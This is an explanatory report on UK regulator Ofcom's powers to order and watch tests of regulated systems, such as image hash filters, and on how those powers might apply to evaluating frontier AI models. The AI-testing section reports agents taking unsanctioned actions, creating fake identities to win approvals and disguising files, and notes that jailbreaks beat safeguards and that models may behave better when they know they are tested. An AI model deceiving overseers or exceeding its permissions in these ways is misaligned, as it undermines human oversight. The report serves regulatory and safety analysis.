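# Powers to require live tests and demonstrations of a regulated system

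## What it means to order a company to test its own system

A testing power lets a regulator order a company to test its own system and report the result. Most regulators can demand documents, but under a testing power the company must also create evidence that did not already exist. The clearest UK example is section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require an online service to generate information by performing a test and to let an official watch the test remotely.

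A regulator is a public body that Parliament has tasked with enforcing rules on an industry. Ofcom already covered broadcasting, telecoms and post when the 2023 Act added social media, search engines and pornography sites. A provider is the company that runs the regulated service or, for artificial intelligence, the company that develops the model. The regulator mostly lacks the provider's knowledge of how the system works, and Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) gives this gap as a reason for having information powers.

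Ofcom usually narrows the gap with an information notice, a formal legal demand that a person supply specified information by a deadline. The notice sets out the questions, Ofcom's reason for asking them, the form the answer should take and the consequences of not answering. The recipient then has a legal duty to answer completely and accurately. Ofcom normally sends a draft first, so that the company can point out an unclear question or a deadline it cannot meet. The Act also requires Ofcom to keep each demand proportionate to how it will use the answer.

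### Four steps of access

Similarly worded notices can give a regulator very different levels of access to a system. A *document demand* asks for records or data that already exist. In a *provider-run test*, the provider's staff carry out a test that the regulator specifies. A *watched test* is a provider-run test that officials observe as it happens, on site or by screen sharing. In a *regulator-run test*, the regulator or an expert it appoints operates the system.

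The differences are easiest to see in a small system with one job. Many sites that host users' pictures run a filter that checks each upload against a list of known illegal images. The usual method is hash matching, which Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) describes in terms of fingerprints. Software converts each known image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores it in a database. When someone uploads a picture, the filter computes its hash and looks for a match. Cryptographic hash matching finds only exact copies, while perceptual hash matching also finds near copies, such as the same photograph resized.

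A perceptual filter therefore needs a threshold for how close a match must be. If engineers loosen it, the filter catches more illegal images but also flags more innocent ones. Recall is the share of illegal images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged images that are illegal. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. Under the draft, providers are to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, review it at least every six months and keep a written record of how they struck it. Ofcom (2026) announced in November that it had spent some months assessing whether services have such filters and had opened two investigations.

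Suppose, then, that Ofcom wants to know whether the filter on one particular site works.

Ofcom could begin by demanding the written record, the six-monthly reviews and the results of any past tests. These documents show what the provider decided, when, and on what evidence. Gaps in them can also be useful evidence, since a provider with no record of weighing precision against recall has probably not weighed them. But Ofcom can't learn anything from the documents that the provider never measured. It also has to trust that the provider handed over the bad results along with the good ones, and that the documents describe the filter now running on the site.

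In a provider-run test, Ofcom decides what to test and would normally set the criteria for the test dataset, the set of inputs used to test the system. If the test concerns a particular kind of illegal content, Ofcom may supply the dataset itself through a secure file transfer. The provider's staff run the images through the filter and send Ofcom the results, usually as totals or percentages.

A provider that picks its own test dataset can, even without meaning to, pick one that makes its system look better than it would in use. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90 of every 100 illegal images and wrongly flags 2 of every 10,000 innocent ones. On a test dataset of 100 illegal and 100 innocent images, it will flag about 90 illegal images and almost certainly no innocent ones, so its precision (the share of flagged images that are illegal) will be 100 per cent. On a million uploads, 100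 of them illegal, the same filter will still catch about 90 but will also flag some 200 innocent images, and its precision will drop to 31 per cent. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools for finding terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Because these tools mostly meet harmless material, a good test dataset would ideally be mostly harmless too.

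When a provider runs the test, Ofcom still has to trust that it does so honestly. Staff could clean up the images before the filter processes them, drop unfavourable results afterwards, or tune the filter to the dataset just for the test. Ofcom concedes in the same document that even if it dictated the dataset to the developers of detection tools, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had tested honestly.

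A watched test deals with part of this. Ofcom's officials follow it on a shared screen while the provider's employees carry it out. The officials can see that the test took place and how the staff did it, check the written results against what they saw, and ask on the spot why someone changed a setting. This makes it much harder for the provider to quietly discard a bad run and report a better one. But the officials have only the provider's word that the program being tested uses the same settings and fingerprint database as the filter that checks users' pictures.

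In a regulator-run test, Ofcom's own staff or its expert would feed images to the filter. They could keep the dataset secret until they used it, gradually alter a known image to find the point at which the filter stops recognising it, and immediately run unplanned tests when a result surprised them. Ofcom would need to trust the provider only on whether the copy under test is the one in service. But the test would depend much more on the regulator's competence, because a badly built dataset or a wrongly configured filter would give Ofcom a wrong result that appears valid.

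Regulator-run testing also costs money and raises legal difficulties. When Ofcom consulted on standards for detection tools, the National Crime Agency asked who could lawfully supply, check and store a dataset containing real images of child abuse. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* (December 2024) had suggested independent testing as an extra stage for tools that first passed a paper assessment. In May 2026 Ofcom advised ministers to adopt the paper assessment alone. The developer would submit evidence, and Ofcom or its appointee would award five points, one point or none for the answer to each question. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom had legal, technical and cost concerns about making independent tests compulsory.

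Ofcom had explained the weaknesses of developers' own tests, but for now it settled for reviewing evidence about those tests. This choice can be defended because the access a regulator needs depends on what it is deciding. Accreditation determines only which tools Ofcom may consider requiring a service to use, and Ofcom can still opt for independent compatibility testing when it orders a particular platform to use one.

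### What testing an AI model involves

An image filter has one job, and each input has a right answer. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has a much less defined job. It can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. No single score covers all of that, so testers separately assess what the model can do, how well its protections hold, and how it tends to behave.

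A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, especially in skills that could cause serious harm. Testers set tasks with checkable outcomes, such as finding a flaw in software, and count the successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done this since 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, of a kind that can require ten years' experience.

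Safeguards, such as refusals and filters, are meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. In a safeguard test, testers try to get past them as an attacker would. One useful measure is how long skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For AISI's testers, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which the department estimates is roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A safeguard test therefore usually produces an estimate of the effort an attacker needs, and seldom a clean pass.

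Tests of how a model tends to behave measure what it does when it has some freedom and no instruction to misbehave. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of cyber security tests over four days in July 2026, by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI identified no real-world harm. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that in one test of a Mythos model, the agent created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files so that they looked harmless. Such tests produce a frequency that depends heavily on the set-up. eWeek ties the July incidents to internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards, and a company could truthfully report a lower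 rate from a more restricted set-up. A model that can recognise when it is being tested may also behave better than it does in use.

The three kinds of test require the model in different states. A safeguard test makes sense only on the version the public will get. A capability test usually requires a version with the refusals removed, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. AISI's researchers therefore remove many of the restrictions found in public versions. A regulator testing a model has to know which version it has and whether that version is the right one for the question, whereas with the image filter it only had to establish that the copy under test was the one in service.

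Capability tests raise a difficulty that tests of the filter do not, because their results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a task when a tester types a bare question may succeed with better instructions, a way to run its own code and a few dozen more attempts. Standard evaluations also cap how much computing power an agent may use, and the AI Security Institute has found that raising the cap changes the capability that testers measure, the difficulty of the tasks that agents solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

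A capability score partly measures the testers as well as the model. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, but a failure shows only that this team, with this budget, did not get it to succeed. When a provider runs the test, it supplies the effort, and it would generally prefer a low score on a dangerous capability. The regulator then has to trust that the staff tried hard, because even an accurate record of the test will not show whether they did.

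### Why Ofcom's power serves as the model

AISI does a lot of this testing, but it is not a regulator. It is a research organisation inside the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it neither approves nor bans models. It gets access to them under voluntary agreements with developers, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. That month a minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again, after it had reportedly gone without several in September. A developer that declines breaks no law, which is why it is worth examining a British power that does oblige companies to run tests for the state.

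Ofcom's power would need adapting. The Act regulates online services, and developing a model does not by itself make a company the provider of an online service. It was also clearly designed for feeds, search results and content filters, where a test runs on a dataset and produces a result.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a demonstration, meaning a provider-run or watched test, suits the evaluation of AI models better than a document demand does. The gain was clear enough for the image filter, because Ofcom got an answer to its own question on its own data. A frontier developer may already hold extensive results from its own evaluations, and a screen-sharing session could add little to them, or could reveal what the write-up left out. The second question is when the regulator has to run the test itself. With the filter, the reason to do so was that the provider might have tampered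 with something out of sight. Elicitation adds a reason that applies even to an honest provider, whose staff may not have found what the model can do.

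## How Ofcom can order a provider to run a test

Ofcom's power to order tests comes from section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, although no subsection grants it explicitly. Subsection (1) allows Ofcom to require a person to provide any information it needs to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them. Subsection (6) gives fourteen examples of these purposes, from checking whether a provider is meeting its duties to writing a code of practice or doing research. Ofcom therefore doesn't have to suspect a breach before it sends a notice. According to its *Consultation on Online Safety Information Guidance* (2024), Ofcom had already sent a number of notices that were not directly about compliance, for example to prepare its proposals on fees.

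### Where the power to require a test comes from

Most information notices ask for something the recipient already has, but subsection (2)(a) also allows Ofcom to require a person to "obtain or generate information". A company can generate information without testing anything, for instance by adding up last month's complaints from three databases. Subsection (2)(a) alone therefore leaves some doubt about whether Ofcom can make a company run its filter on pictures that no user uploaded and report the results.

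Subsection (3) removes most of that doubt. It allows Ofcom to require certain recipients to let an official watch their systems remotely, and (3)(b) covers information from a "test or demonstration of a kind required by a notice under subsection (1)". Those words make sense only if a notice under subsection (1) can require a test. Ofcom makes the same inference in a footnote to its February 2025 guidance, where it concedes that subsections (1) and (2) do not explicitly give it the power. The equivalent footnote in the July 2024 draft, *Annex 1 Online Safety Information Guidance*, quoted (3)(b) without stating the inference.

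The inference looks sound because courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words redundant, and (3)(b) would have nothing to apply to if no notice could ever require a test. Subsection (6)(f) also supports it. It allows Ofcom to demand information to assess how accurate and effective a technology is, where Ofcom has ordered a service to use it. It is hard to see how anyone could assess that without running the technology.

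A company resisting such an order could reply that Parliament grants this power expressly when it means to. Schedule 12 to the same Act, on audits and inspections, mentions specified tests, and the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, has an express power to require a test. The company might have a stronger argument about method. On a narrow reading, Ofcom may ask what share of illegal images a filter catches, but the company decides how to find out. However, (3)(b) refers to tests "of a kind" that a notice requires, which suggests that the notice can specify the kind of test. Section 102 also requires Ofcom to specify or describe the information it wants. Ofcom could ask how many of 12,000 particular images the filter flags, which the company could answer only by running the filter on them.

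The wording is much less clear about how far a company must go to make a test possible. Running a filter on new inputs plainly generates information. An order to build a second copy of a system, or to change its behaviour to expose something its normal settings hide, looks more like an order to make a product. The distinction matters much more for a frontier model than for an image filter, because a capability test usually needs a version with the refusals removed. A court might accept such an order as a proportionate way of generating the information, but neither the Act nor Ofcom's guidance settles the question.

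### Who can receive a notice, and the limits on it

Subsection (5) lists who can receive a notice. The list includes providers of search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. It also includes companies that support a regulated service, such as payment firms and advertising networks, and those that could cut off access to it, such as app stores and internet access providers. Ofcom can also send a notice to a company that used to belong to one of these groups, for information about that period.

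Paragraph (f) adds anyone else who appears to Ofcom to have the information or to be able to generate or obtain it. This is probably the most useful part of the list for testing, because many sites license their filters from a specialist vendor, which may be the only company able to run the software under controlled conditions. Paragraph (f) could also cover the developer of an AI model built into a social network's app, as long as Ofcom needed the information for its online safety work. But Ofcom can't require remote viewing from a paragraph (f) recipient, so under this section it could order a vendor to run a test but not watch it. Ofcom's inference from (3)(b) is also a little weaker here, because subsection (3) does not apply to these recipients. The argument that Ofcom can order them to run tests rests mostly on the word "generate", which appears in both (2)(a) and (5)(f).

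Under subsection (4), Ofcom must use the power in proportion to how it will use the information. An expensive test is easier to justify when Ofcom is deciding whether to act against a provider than when it wants background for a report. Ofcom generally weighs the recipient's size, the cost and feasibility of complying, how robust the evidence has to be and whether it could get the information elsewhere. When several of its powers would work, it typically picks the least burdensome one that still meets its aims. A document demand will usually be cheaper for the company than a test, so in practice Ofcom needs some reason to think that existing records will not be enough.

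The Federation of Small Businesses, a lobby group for small firms, asked Ofcom to consider what software and technology a firm uses before ordering a test. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, argued that every platform posing significant risks should answer in full. Ofcom answered the 17 consultation responses in its *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* (2025). It promised to judge proportionality case by case and to seek the least intrusive method, but it did not exempt firms by size. A firm that thinks a notice is disproportionate can write to the director responsible. If it thinks the notice is unlawful, Ofcom points it to judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, though this is expensive for a company with a handful of staff.

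Subsection (9) excludes material that a company could withhold in court under legal professional privilege, which protects communications made to get legal advice or conduct litigation. Ofcom expects a company that withholds something on this ground to summarise it and explain the claim, and notes that merely sending a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. The exclusion probably matters less for tests than for documents. If a provider commissioned an evaluation of its filter through its lawyers during a lawsuit, Ofcom might be unable to demand that evaluation, but it could still order a new test of the same filter. The provider would find it hard to claim privilege for results it produced to answer a notice.

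A provider cannot refuse to run a test on the ground of commercial secrecy. The provider can mark the results as confidential, and section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to disclose information about a business unless the business consents or the law permits the disclosure. Ofcom confirms that this protection covers the results of tests it orders.

### From draft notice to result

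Nearly all the detail about how a test would run is in Ofcom's guidance, which Ofcom can depart from in a particular case if it explains why. Ofcom has updated the guidance since February 2025, but the changes it lists on the consultation's web page (Ofcom's *Statement*, 2024) concern investigations into children's deaths.

#### The draft

Ofcom generally sends a notice in draft first. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, wanted Ofcom to promise that it always would, and Google and Meta thought the list of exceptions was too broad. An unnamed respondent objected to drafts altogether, arguing that a company that receives one learns that it is under scrutiny and has time to suppress or conceal information. Ofcom kept its general rule, but said it is unlikely to send a draft if it fears that documents will disappear. It added that a provider commits a crime if it suppresses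 information after the final notice.

This reply suits documents better than tests. A company cannot destroy the result of a test it has not yet run, but it can improve its filter between the draft and final notices, so that the test measures the improved version. That is acceptable if Ofcom mainly wants the filter to work, but if Ofcom is investigating whether the filter worked earlier, the test can no longer provide that evidence. Ofcom could then use its catch-all exception for any case in which it thinks a draft inappropriate.

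#### The parameters

The notice will typically set out the parameters, or fixed conditions, of the test. Ofcom does not list them and expects their detail to vary. For an image filter, they would presumably include the software's version and settings, the images, the number of runs and what the staff must count. One respondent wanted Ofcom to confirm that it would discuss every parameter in advance, and the Federation of Small Businesses wanted to see them in a draft. Ofcom kept its wording, which says it will "generally" discuss them.

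Ofcom doesn't expect to require open-ended or continuous tests, and it will limit a test to the time that is necessary and proportionate. The 2024 draft had no such limit, so an order to test the algorithm that chooses what appears in users' feeds could have turned into permanent monitoring of the service. Ofcom may still ask for a re-run later, for example to check whether a provider's fix has worked. It might well do so without first sending the provider a draft of the order, since its exceptions include requests that repeat earlier questions.

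#### The test dataset

The inputs for a test can come from three places:

- **Ofcom's criteria.** The provider assembles a dataset that meets criteria in the notice. Ofcom generally expects to set criteria of this kind.
- **Ofcom's own files.** Ofcom supplies the dataset, usually ahead of the test and possibly under a password. Its example of a suitable case in the 2024 draft was a test of software that estimates a user's age, and in the final version it is a test of software that detects one kind of illegal content.
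- **The provider's service.** The provider draws the dataset from its own service, again to Ofcom's criteria, such as a representative sample of users from certain demographic groups.

Ofcom expects to use data from the service when it cannot assemble a suitable dataset itself, for example one of content that the service considers a breach of its own terms. Only the company knows what it treats as a breach, so only the company can build that dataset and label the correct answers. Such a test could show whether a filter agrees with the company's moderators, but not whether the moderators were right.

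The dispute over datasets was mostly about time. Google argued that building a dataset from its own service in compliance with data protection law would take more than seven calendar days. Ofcom answered that seven days is only the statutory minimum when it wants to watch a test remotely, and that it would set proportionate deadlines and hear comments on them at the draft stage. A test without remote viewing has no statutory minimum notice. But Ofcom can stagger the deadlines in a notice, with an early one for existing records and a later one for whatever the company has to generate.

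Another respondent doubted whether companies could always meet Ofcom's criteria, since a service may have no way of knowing its users' demographic characteristics, for example. In response, Ofcom added to the guidance that in most cases it will discuss the criteria with the service beforehand.

#### The test environment

Some companies keep a test environment, a separate copy of their system on dedicated servers. Ofcom's 2024 draft said it would generally ask for the test environment to be used where one was available. Google wanted Ofcom to rule out tests on live users, for privacy and security reasons, and another company feared that such tests would damage users' trust. A third respondent urged Ofcom to keep the option. Ofcom kept it but narrowed it. Under the final text, Ofcom expects to use live servers only rarely, and only if the test environment is missing or unsuitable and the effect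 on users, such as slower responses, is proportionate.

That concession addresses disruption to the service more than privacy. A provider can run a test on its live servers with files supplied by Ofcom, without using any user's data, and it can also load real users' data into a test environment. The choice of server therefore does not by itself protect users' data. That protection has to come from data protection law, which applies in either case. The concession may also help large companies more than small ones, because a small site is less likely to have a test environment and so more likely to face a test on its live servers.

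#### The results

The provider must send Ofcom the information the test generated, usually in aggregate form. Ofcom does not expect to need personal data in most cases. An established business should have a senior manager sign off its answer and should explain any doubts about the answer's accuracy. The notice specifies which totals the provider reports, so Ofcom has to decide before the test which differences it will want to see.

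### A worked example

The site, the notice and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Ofcom wants to know whether a photo-sharing site catches known terrorist propaganda. The site uses perceptual hash matching, and its records show that nobody has ever tested the filter on altered copies. Ofcom sends a draft notice with these terms:

- **Purpose:** to assess whether the site is meeting its duties on illegal content.
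- **Dataset:** 12,000 images, which Ofcom will supply. Of these, 2,000 are propaganda images that the site's database ought to cover, some of them altered. The other 10,000 are harmless, and 1,000 of those are news photographs of attacks and armed groups.
- **Environment:** the site's test server, with the filter at the same threshold as on the live service.
- **Procedure:** one run through all the images.
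- **Results:** the number of images flagged in each of five groups, in a spreadsheet, within 21 days.

The company points out that the fingerprint database on its test server is two months old. Ofcom changes the final notice to require the staff to copy across the current database first, so that the test measures the filter now in use.

The staff run the test and report the figures in the third column below. The company then adds some missing fingerprints to its database and loosens the matching threshold, and Ofcom orders a re-run.

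| Group | Images | Flagged, first run | Flagged, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of propaganda | 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Resized copies | 600 | 510 (85%) | 570 (95%) |
| Cropped or mirrored copies | 400 | 120 (30%) | 300 (75%) |
| **All propaganda** | **2,000** | **1,620 (81%)** | **1,870 (93.5%)** |
| Ordinary photographs | 9,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| News photographs | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 91 (9.1%) |
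| **All harmless images** | **10,000** | **40 (0.4%)** | **100 (1%)** |

In the first run, the hit rate (recall) is 1,620 out of 2,000, or 81 per cent. The false alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000 harmless images, or 0.4 per cent.

If Ofcom had asked only for these two totals, it would have seen a decent filter that misses about one image in five. The breakdown shows that 280 of the 380 missed images were cropped or mirrored, so anyone who crops a known image has a good chance of getting it through. The filter also missed ten exact copies. A hash filter should match every exact copy of an image in its database, so those ten images were probably not in the database.

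After the changes, the filter misses 130 propaganda images instead of 380, but false alarms rise from 40 to 100, and 55 of the 60 extra ones are news photographs. Ofcom now has to judge whether the site can accept the extra false alarms, perhaps by having a moderator check each match before removing anything. Ofcom would do better to use fresh images of the same kinds for the re-run, because by then the company has had the original set for weeks.

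### False answers and named managers

A provider of a regulated service commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information in response to a notice about that service, or if it intentionally suppresses, destroys or alters information to keep it from Ofcom. Both offences can lead to a fine or imprisonment. Neither applies to an outside recipient of a notice, such as a software vendor, but Ofcom can take enforcement action against a vendor that answers inaccurately.

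Ofcom may also require a provider that is a company or other organisation to name one senior manager who can ensure that it complies. If the provider then commits one of these offences, the manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Ofcom decides case by case whether to ask for a name, taking into account the provider's record of answering earlier notices.

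Meta worried that Ofcom might formally demand information that Ofcom knew a company could not produce, exposing the company to prosecution. Ofcom confirmed that it may send such a notice to put the company's inability on record, but said that a company that accurately explains why it cannot answer will face no penalty.

The offences therefore cover lying and recklessness, but not honest tests that reveal little. A provider complies if it runs exactly the test in the notice and reports the numbers truthfully, even if the test was poor. For an AI model, that could include a test in which staff made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, unless the notice specified how much effort Ofcom required.

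## How Ofcom can watch a test

Ofcom can watch a test as well as order one, in three ways. It can require a company to let it watch remotely, inspect business premises in the UK and have a test performed there, or audit the provider. In each case the company's staff run the system and Ofcom only watches.

### Watching from elsewhere

Under section 100(3) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require a company to "take steps" so that an authorised official can view its systems remotely. Ofcom calls such an order a Remote Viewing Information Notice, or remote viewing notice for short. Ofcom can use it to watch a test it has ordered and see the results as the system produces them. It can also watch a system in ordinary use. An official might ask to see how a social network's recommendation algorithm picks the next posts for an account.

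Ofcom can send a remote viewing notice to a company that currently runs a regulated service, supports one or could cut off access to it, but not to a company that has left the business. Ofcom probably can't send one to a vendor of image filters either. It could argue that the vendor provides an "ancillary service", which the Act defines as one that directly or indirectly facilitates a regulated service, but the examples in Ofcom's guidance are mostly payment, search and advertising services. Ofcom could more simply order the site that uses the filter to demonstrate it.

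The company gets at least seven days' notice, and at the draft stage it can comment on the technical arrangements and agree a date and time with Ofcom. Ofcom generally expects an ordinary video call with screen sharing to be enough. The official watching the test needs written authorisation from Ofcom and must prove their identity if the company asks. Ofcom may record the session only where this is necessary and proportionate. It will probably also want the results in writing for its records. It can set a later date for anything that needs further analysis.

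Ofcom expects to use this power less often than ordinary information notices, and typically in more serious or complex cases. It considers how complicated the system is, where the company is based, whether another power would achieve the same at less cost, and whether encryption would limit what it could see. Location may be decisive, because Ofcom probably has no other way to watch a company's systems in real time if the company has no premises in the UK.

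### Why Ofcom can't touch the controls

Section 100(3) gives Ofcom only a right to view. Ofcom accepts that it cannot directly control a service, even when the test runs on the live version. Employees of the service perform every test, and Ofcom cannot alter any part of the service or the test set-up. It also cannot make infrastructure companies create ways around encryption.

Ofcom still decides much in advance by setting the conditions and dataset in the notice. The restriction matters most when something unexpected happens. Suppose a filter misses a cropped picture, and the official wants to know whether it would also miss the picture with less cut off. The official can't run that test but can ask the employee to, and a cooperative employee may well agree. If the employee refuses, Ofcom would probably have to send a new notice and wait another seven days, because a notice must specify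 or describe the information Ofcom wants. Ofcom might avoid this by writing some flexibility into the original notice, for instance by requiring staff to run up to 200 extra images that the official picks during the call. That arguably describes the information well enough, though the guidance doesn't address this.

Ofcom expects to talk regularly with the company's employees during a session, but section 100(3) does not itself oblige them to answer questions. Ofcom can, however, require an explanation of any document the company produces in response to the notice, which would include written results. Once it has opened an investigation, it can also require employees to attend an interview.

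### Inspections and audits

Schedule 12 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to enter premises without a warrant if it believes that a provider uses them to run a regulated service. It must give the occupier, normally the provider, seven days' notice. With the same notice, it can require the occupier to perform a specified test during the visit.

Officials have more powers on site than on a call. They can inspect documents and equipment, copy documents, and require anyone present to provide relevant information or explain a document. An official who doubted that the filter being demonstrated was the one in service could ask on the spot for records of recent software changes. Ofcom doesn't need to suspect a breach before it inspects, but it can use these powers only as far as its functions under the Act require.

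The premises must be in the UK and can't be someone's home. The Act does not expressly require the system to be there. Officials view the test "using equipment or a device on the premises", so a laptop in a London office connected to test servers in California would probably be enough. But someone in London would have to be able to run the test, and a company whose UK office only sells advertising may have nobody who can.

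An audit formally checks whether a provider is complying with its duties, or how likely it is to fail. Ofcom must give the provider at least 28 days' notice and can make it pay some or all of the reasonable costs. Ofcom can require the provider to perform a test, demonstrate in real time how its algorithms work, explain what officials see and make willing staff available for interview. Ofcom can later withdraw the audit notice or make it less onerous, but not more onerous. To add a test halfway through, Ofcom would presumably have to issue a new notice and wait another 28 days, or use one of its other powers.

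Ofcom set a high threshold for inspections and audits, and some respondents to its consultation thought it too high. UK Finance, which represents banks, argued that Ofcom should not limit audits to serious or complex cases. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, feared that audits would happen only after a system had done significant harm. Ofcom kept the threshold because it regards entering a company's premises as a serious step. In February 2025 it had not carried out an audit under the Act, and when Meta asked what would lead to one, Ofcom replied that its approach would develop over time.

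Another respondent worried that seven days' warning of an inspection would let a provider hide evidence. Ofcom answered that Parliament had fixed the period and that it is an offence to destroy evidence that the inspection notice asks for. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can ask a justice of the peace for a warrant, for example when the provider refused to perform a test at an earlier inspection or when a warning would defeat the purpose. Officials can then arrive unannounced, search, seize equipment and operate it to extract stored information. But their listed powers do not include ordering a test, so Ofcom cannot require a live test without warning.

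### Bringing in an independent expert

Under section 104, Ofcom can obtain a report from a "skilled person", meaning someone with the expertise to investigate questions that Ofcom sets. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or make the provider appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. It can do this to assess a possible breach or, if a provider may be at risk of one, to understand that risk. It might do so when a subject is too technical for its own staff, or when a provider can't or won't supply what Ofcom needs. Ofcom must obtain a report from an expert it has appointed itself before it orders a service to use technology against terrorism or child abuse content.

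The provider pays the expert directly and must give "all such assistance" as the expert may reasonably require to prepare the report. Its current and former staff, other internet companies, and contractors whose services relate to the subject of the report have the same duty to assist. A filter vendor would therefore have to help the expert, even if Ofcom could not make the vendor show its software on a call.

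Section 104 does not limit the expert to viewing. An expert could argue that reasonable assistance includes a login or a copy to test, because nobody can report properly on a filter without running it. The provider could reply that assistance means help from its staff, and that Parliament is unlikely to have given a hired expert more control than Ofcom. Neither the Act nor Ofcom's guidance resolves this. The wording seems to favour the expert, at least where a test environment exists and access to it would put no users at risk.

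The consultation responses were mostly about who would choose the expert. techUK wanted the provider to offer a shortlist, since companies know the field and may need to keep trade secrets from particular people. The NSPCC, a children's charity, thought it would sometimes be wrong to let a service under suspicion choose. Ofcom can still either appoint the expert itself or have the provider do so, but it will approve a provider's choice only if the expert has the right skills and no conflict of interest. It generally won't let the provider comment on a draft of the report, because the provider can respond later if Ofcom proposes to act on it.

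The routes differ as follows.

| Route | Who operates the system | Where Ofcom can use it | Minimum notice | What Ofcom sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote viewing notice | The company's employees | Anywhere, even if the company has no UK premises | 7 days | A live system or a test on a shared screen, usually with written results |
| Inspection without a warrant | The company's employees | UK business premises | 7 days | The service at work, a specified test, documents and equipment |
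| Audit | The provider's employees | UK business premises | 28 days | The same, plus demonstrations of algorithms and interviews with willing staff |
| Warrant | Officials, but only to extract stored information | UK business premises | None | Documents, stored data and equipment, but no test |
| Skilled person's report | Unsettled | Not tied to any premises | None in the Act | The expert's findings |

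### What watching adds to a written result

In the invented test of a photo-sharing site, the filter missed 280 of the 400 cropped or mirrored images. Suppose the software couldn't open 60 of these because of their file type, showed an error message for each, and counted them as not flagged. The company's spreadsheet would show only the totals Ofcom had asked for, and Ofcom would conclude that the filter was bad at recognising such images. An official on the call would see the errors as they happened and could ask about them. The company could fix a file-type problem quickly, whereas loosening the matching threshold would do nothing for those 60 images.

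Watching also shows Ofcom how much work the result took. If the staff had to restart the run twice, Ofcom would want to know, even if there was an innocent reason.

The official sees only what the employee puts on the screen, which may be only the filter's output. The official also can't tell from the session what the staff did the day before. Ofcom can reduce the problem by listing in the notice what must be visible, such as the version number and the threshold, but it has to know enough about the system to ask for the right things.

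The Children's Commissioner's Office, which represents children's interests in England, called the view through screen sharing "two-dimensional and time limited". It pointed out that nobody checks the software's accuracy, and it wanted an independent observer at the test site. Ofcom replied that the Act did not allow for an observer and that the offence of giving false information made one unnecessary. That offence covers falsified results, but not a screen that accurately shows too little. An inspection would help more, provided the staff who run the system work in the UK.

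The same office wanted tests that run continuously over a period, because a one-off test would miss harm that an algorithm causes gradually. Ofcom doesn't expect to order continuous tests, but an information notice can require information at specified intervals, so Ofcom could order a short test every week for two months and watch some of the runs. This would show whether, for example, a test account's feed was getting steadily worse, without Ofcom having to monitor the service permanently.

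### Objections to remote viewing

Google wanted Ofcom to promise to use remote viewing only as a last resort, when it had no other way to get the information. Lord Allan of Hallam had made a milder request in the House of Lords debate on the legislation, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*. He asked that Ofcom view a test remotely only if the company could not have provided the information in writing. Another respondent wanted Ofcom to keep discretion to use the power more widely. Ofcom declined to say more than that it would typically use the power in more serious or complex cases.

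Ofcom was probably right to refuse the stricter rule, which would have made remote viewing a last resort. Ofcom would then have had to consider an inspection or an audit first, and both are more intrusive than a video call. The Federation of Small Businesses welcomed remote viewing for this reason, as an alternative to the formal audit and inspection powers. Lord Allan's version is more workable because it fits Ofcom's general preference for the least burdensome power, though even a good written answer can leave out something an official would have noticed by watching the test.

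A second complaint was about users' privacy. While the Bill was before Parliament, techUK urged the government to let Ofcom view systems only in a test environment, so that officials would not see live user data. The Act contains no such limit, and since Ofcom can ask to watch a system in normal operation, some sessions could well involve real users. Ofcom says it will view only the personal data it needs and will discuss with the company beforehand how to avoid showing the rest. Google asked for a separate assessment of the effect on users each time. Ofcom replied that it already weighs privacy when it decides whether to use any of its information powers.

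The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was more concerned about security. *The Information Commissioner’s response to Ofcom’s consultation on Draft Online Safety Information* says remote viewing might put the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of a company's systems at risk. techUK also saw a threat to how the sites function. In response, Ofcom added to its guidance that it expects screen sharing to be enough, and referred companies to the ICO's advice on data security. Screen sharing addresses much of this concern, because Ofcom's official doesn't need a login and can't change anything.

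It doesn't address Google's more specific fear that people could use what Ofcom sees to game Google's systems. A recording of a filter failing on particular kinds of image would help anyone trying to get such images past it. Google wanted Ofcom to confirm that it could not disclose the information without the company's consent. Ofcom declined because the confidentiality rules have exceptions, but it said it would normally warn the company first and hear its views. A provider with this worry may want to ask at the draft stage whether Ofcom intends to record the session.

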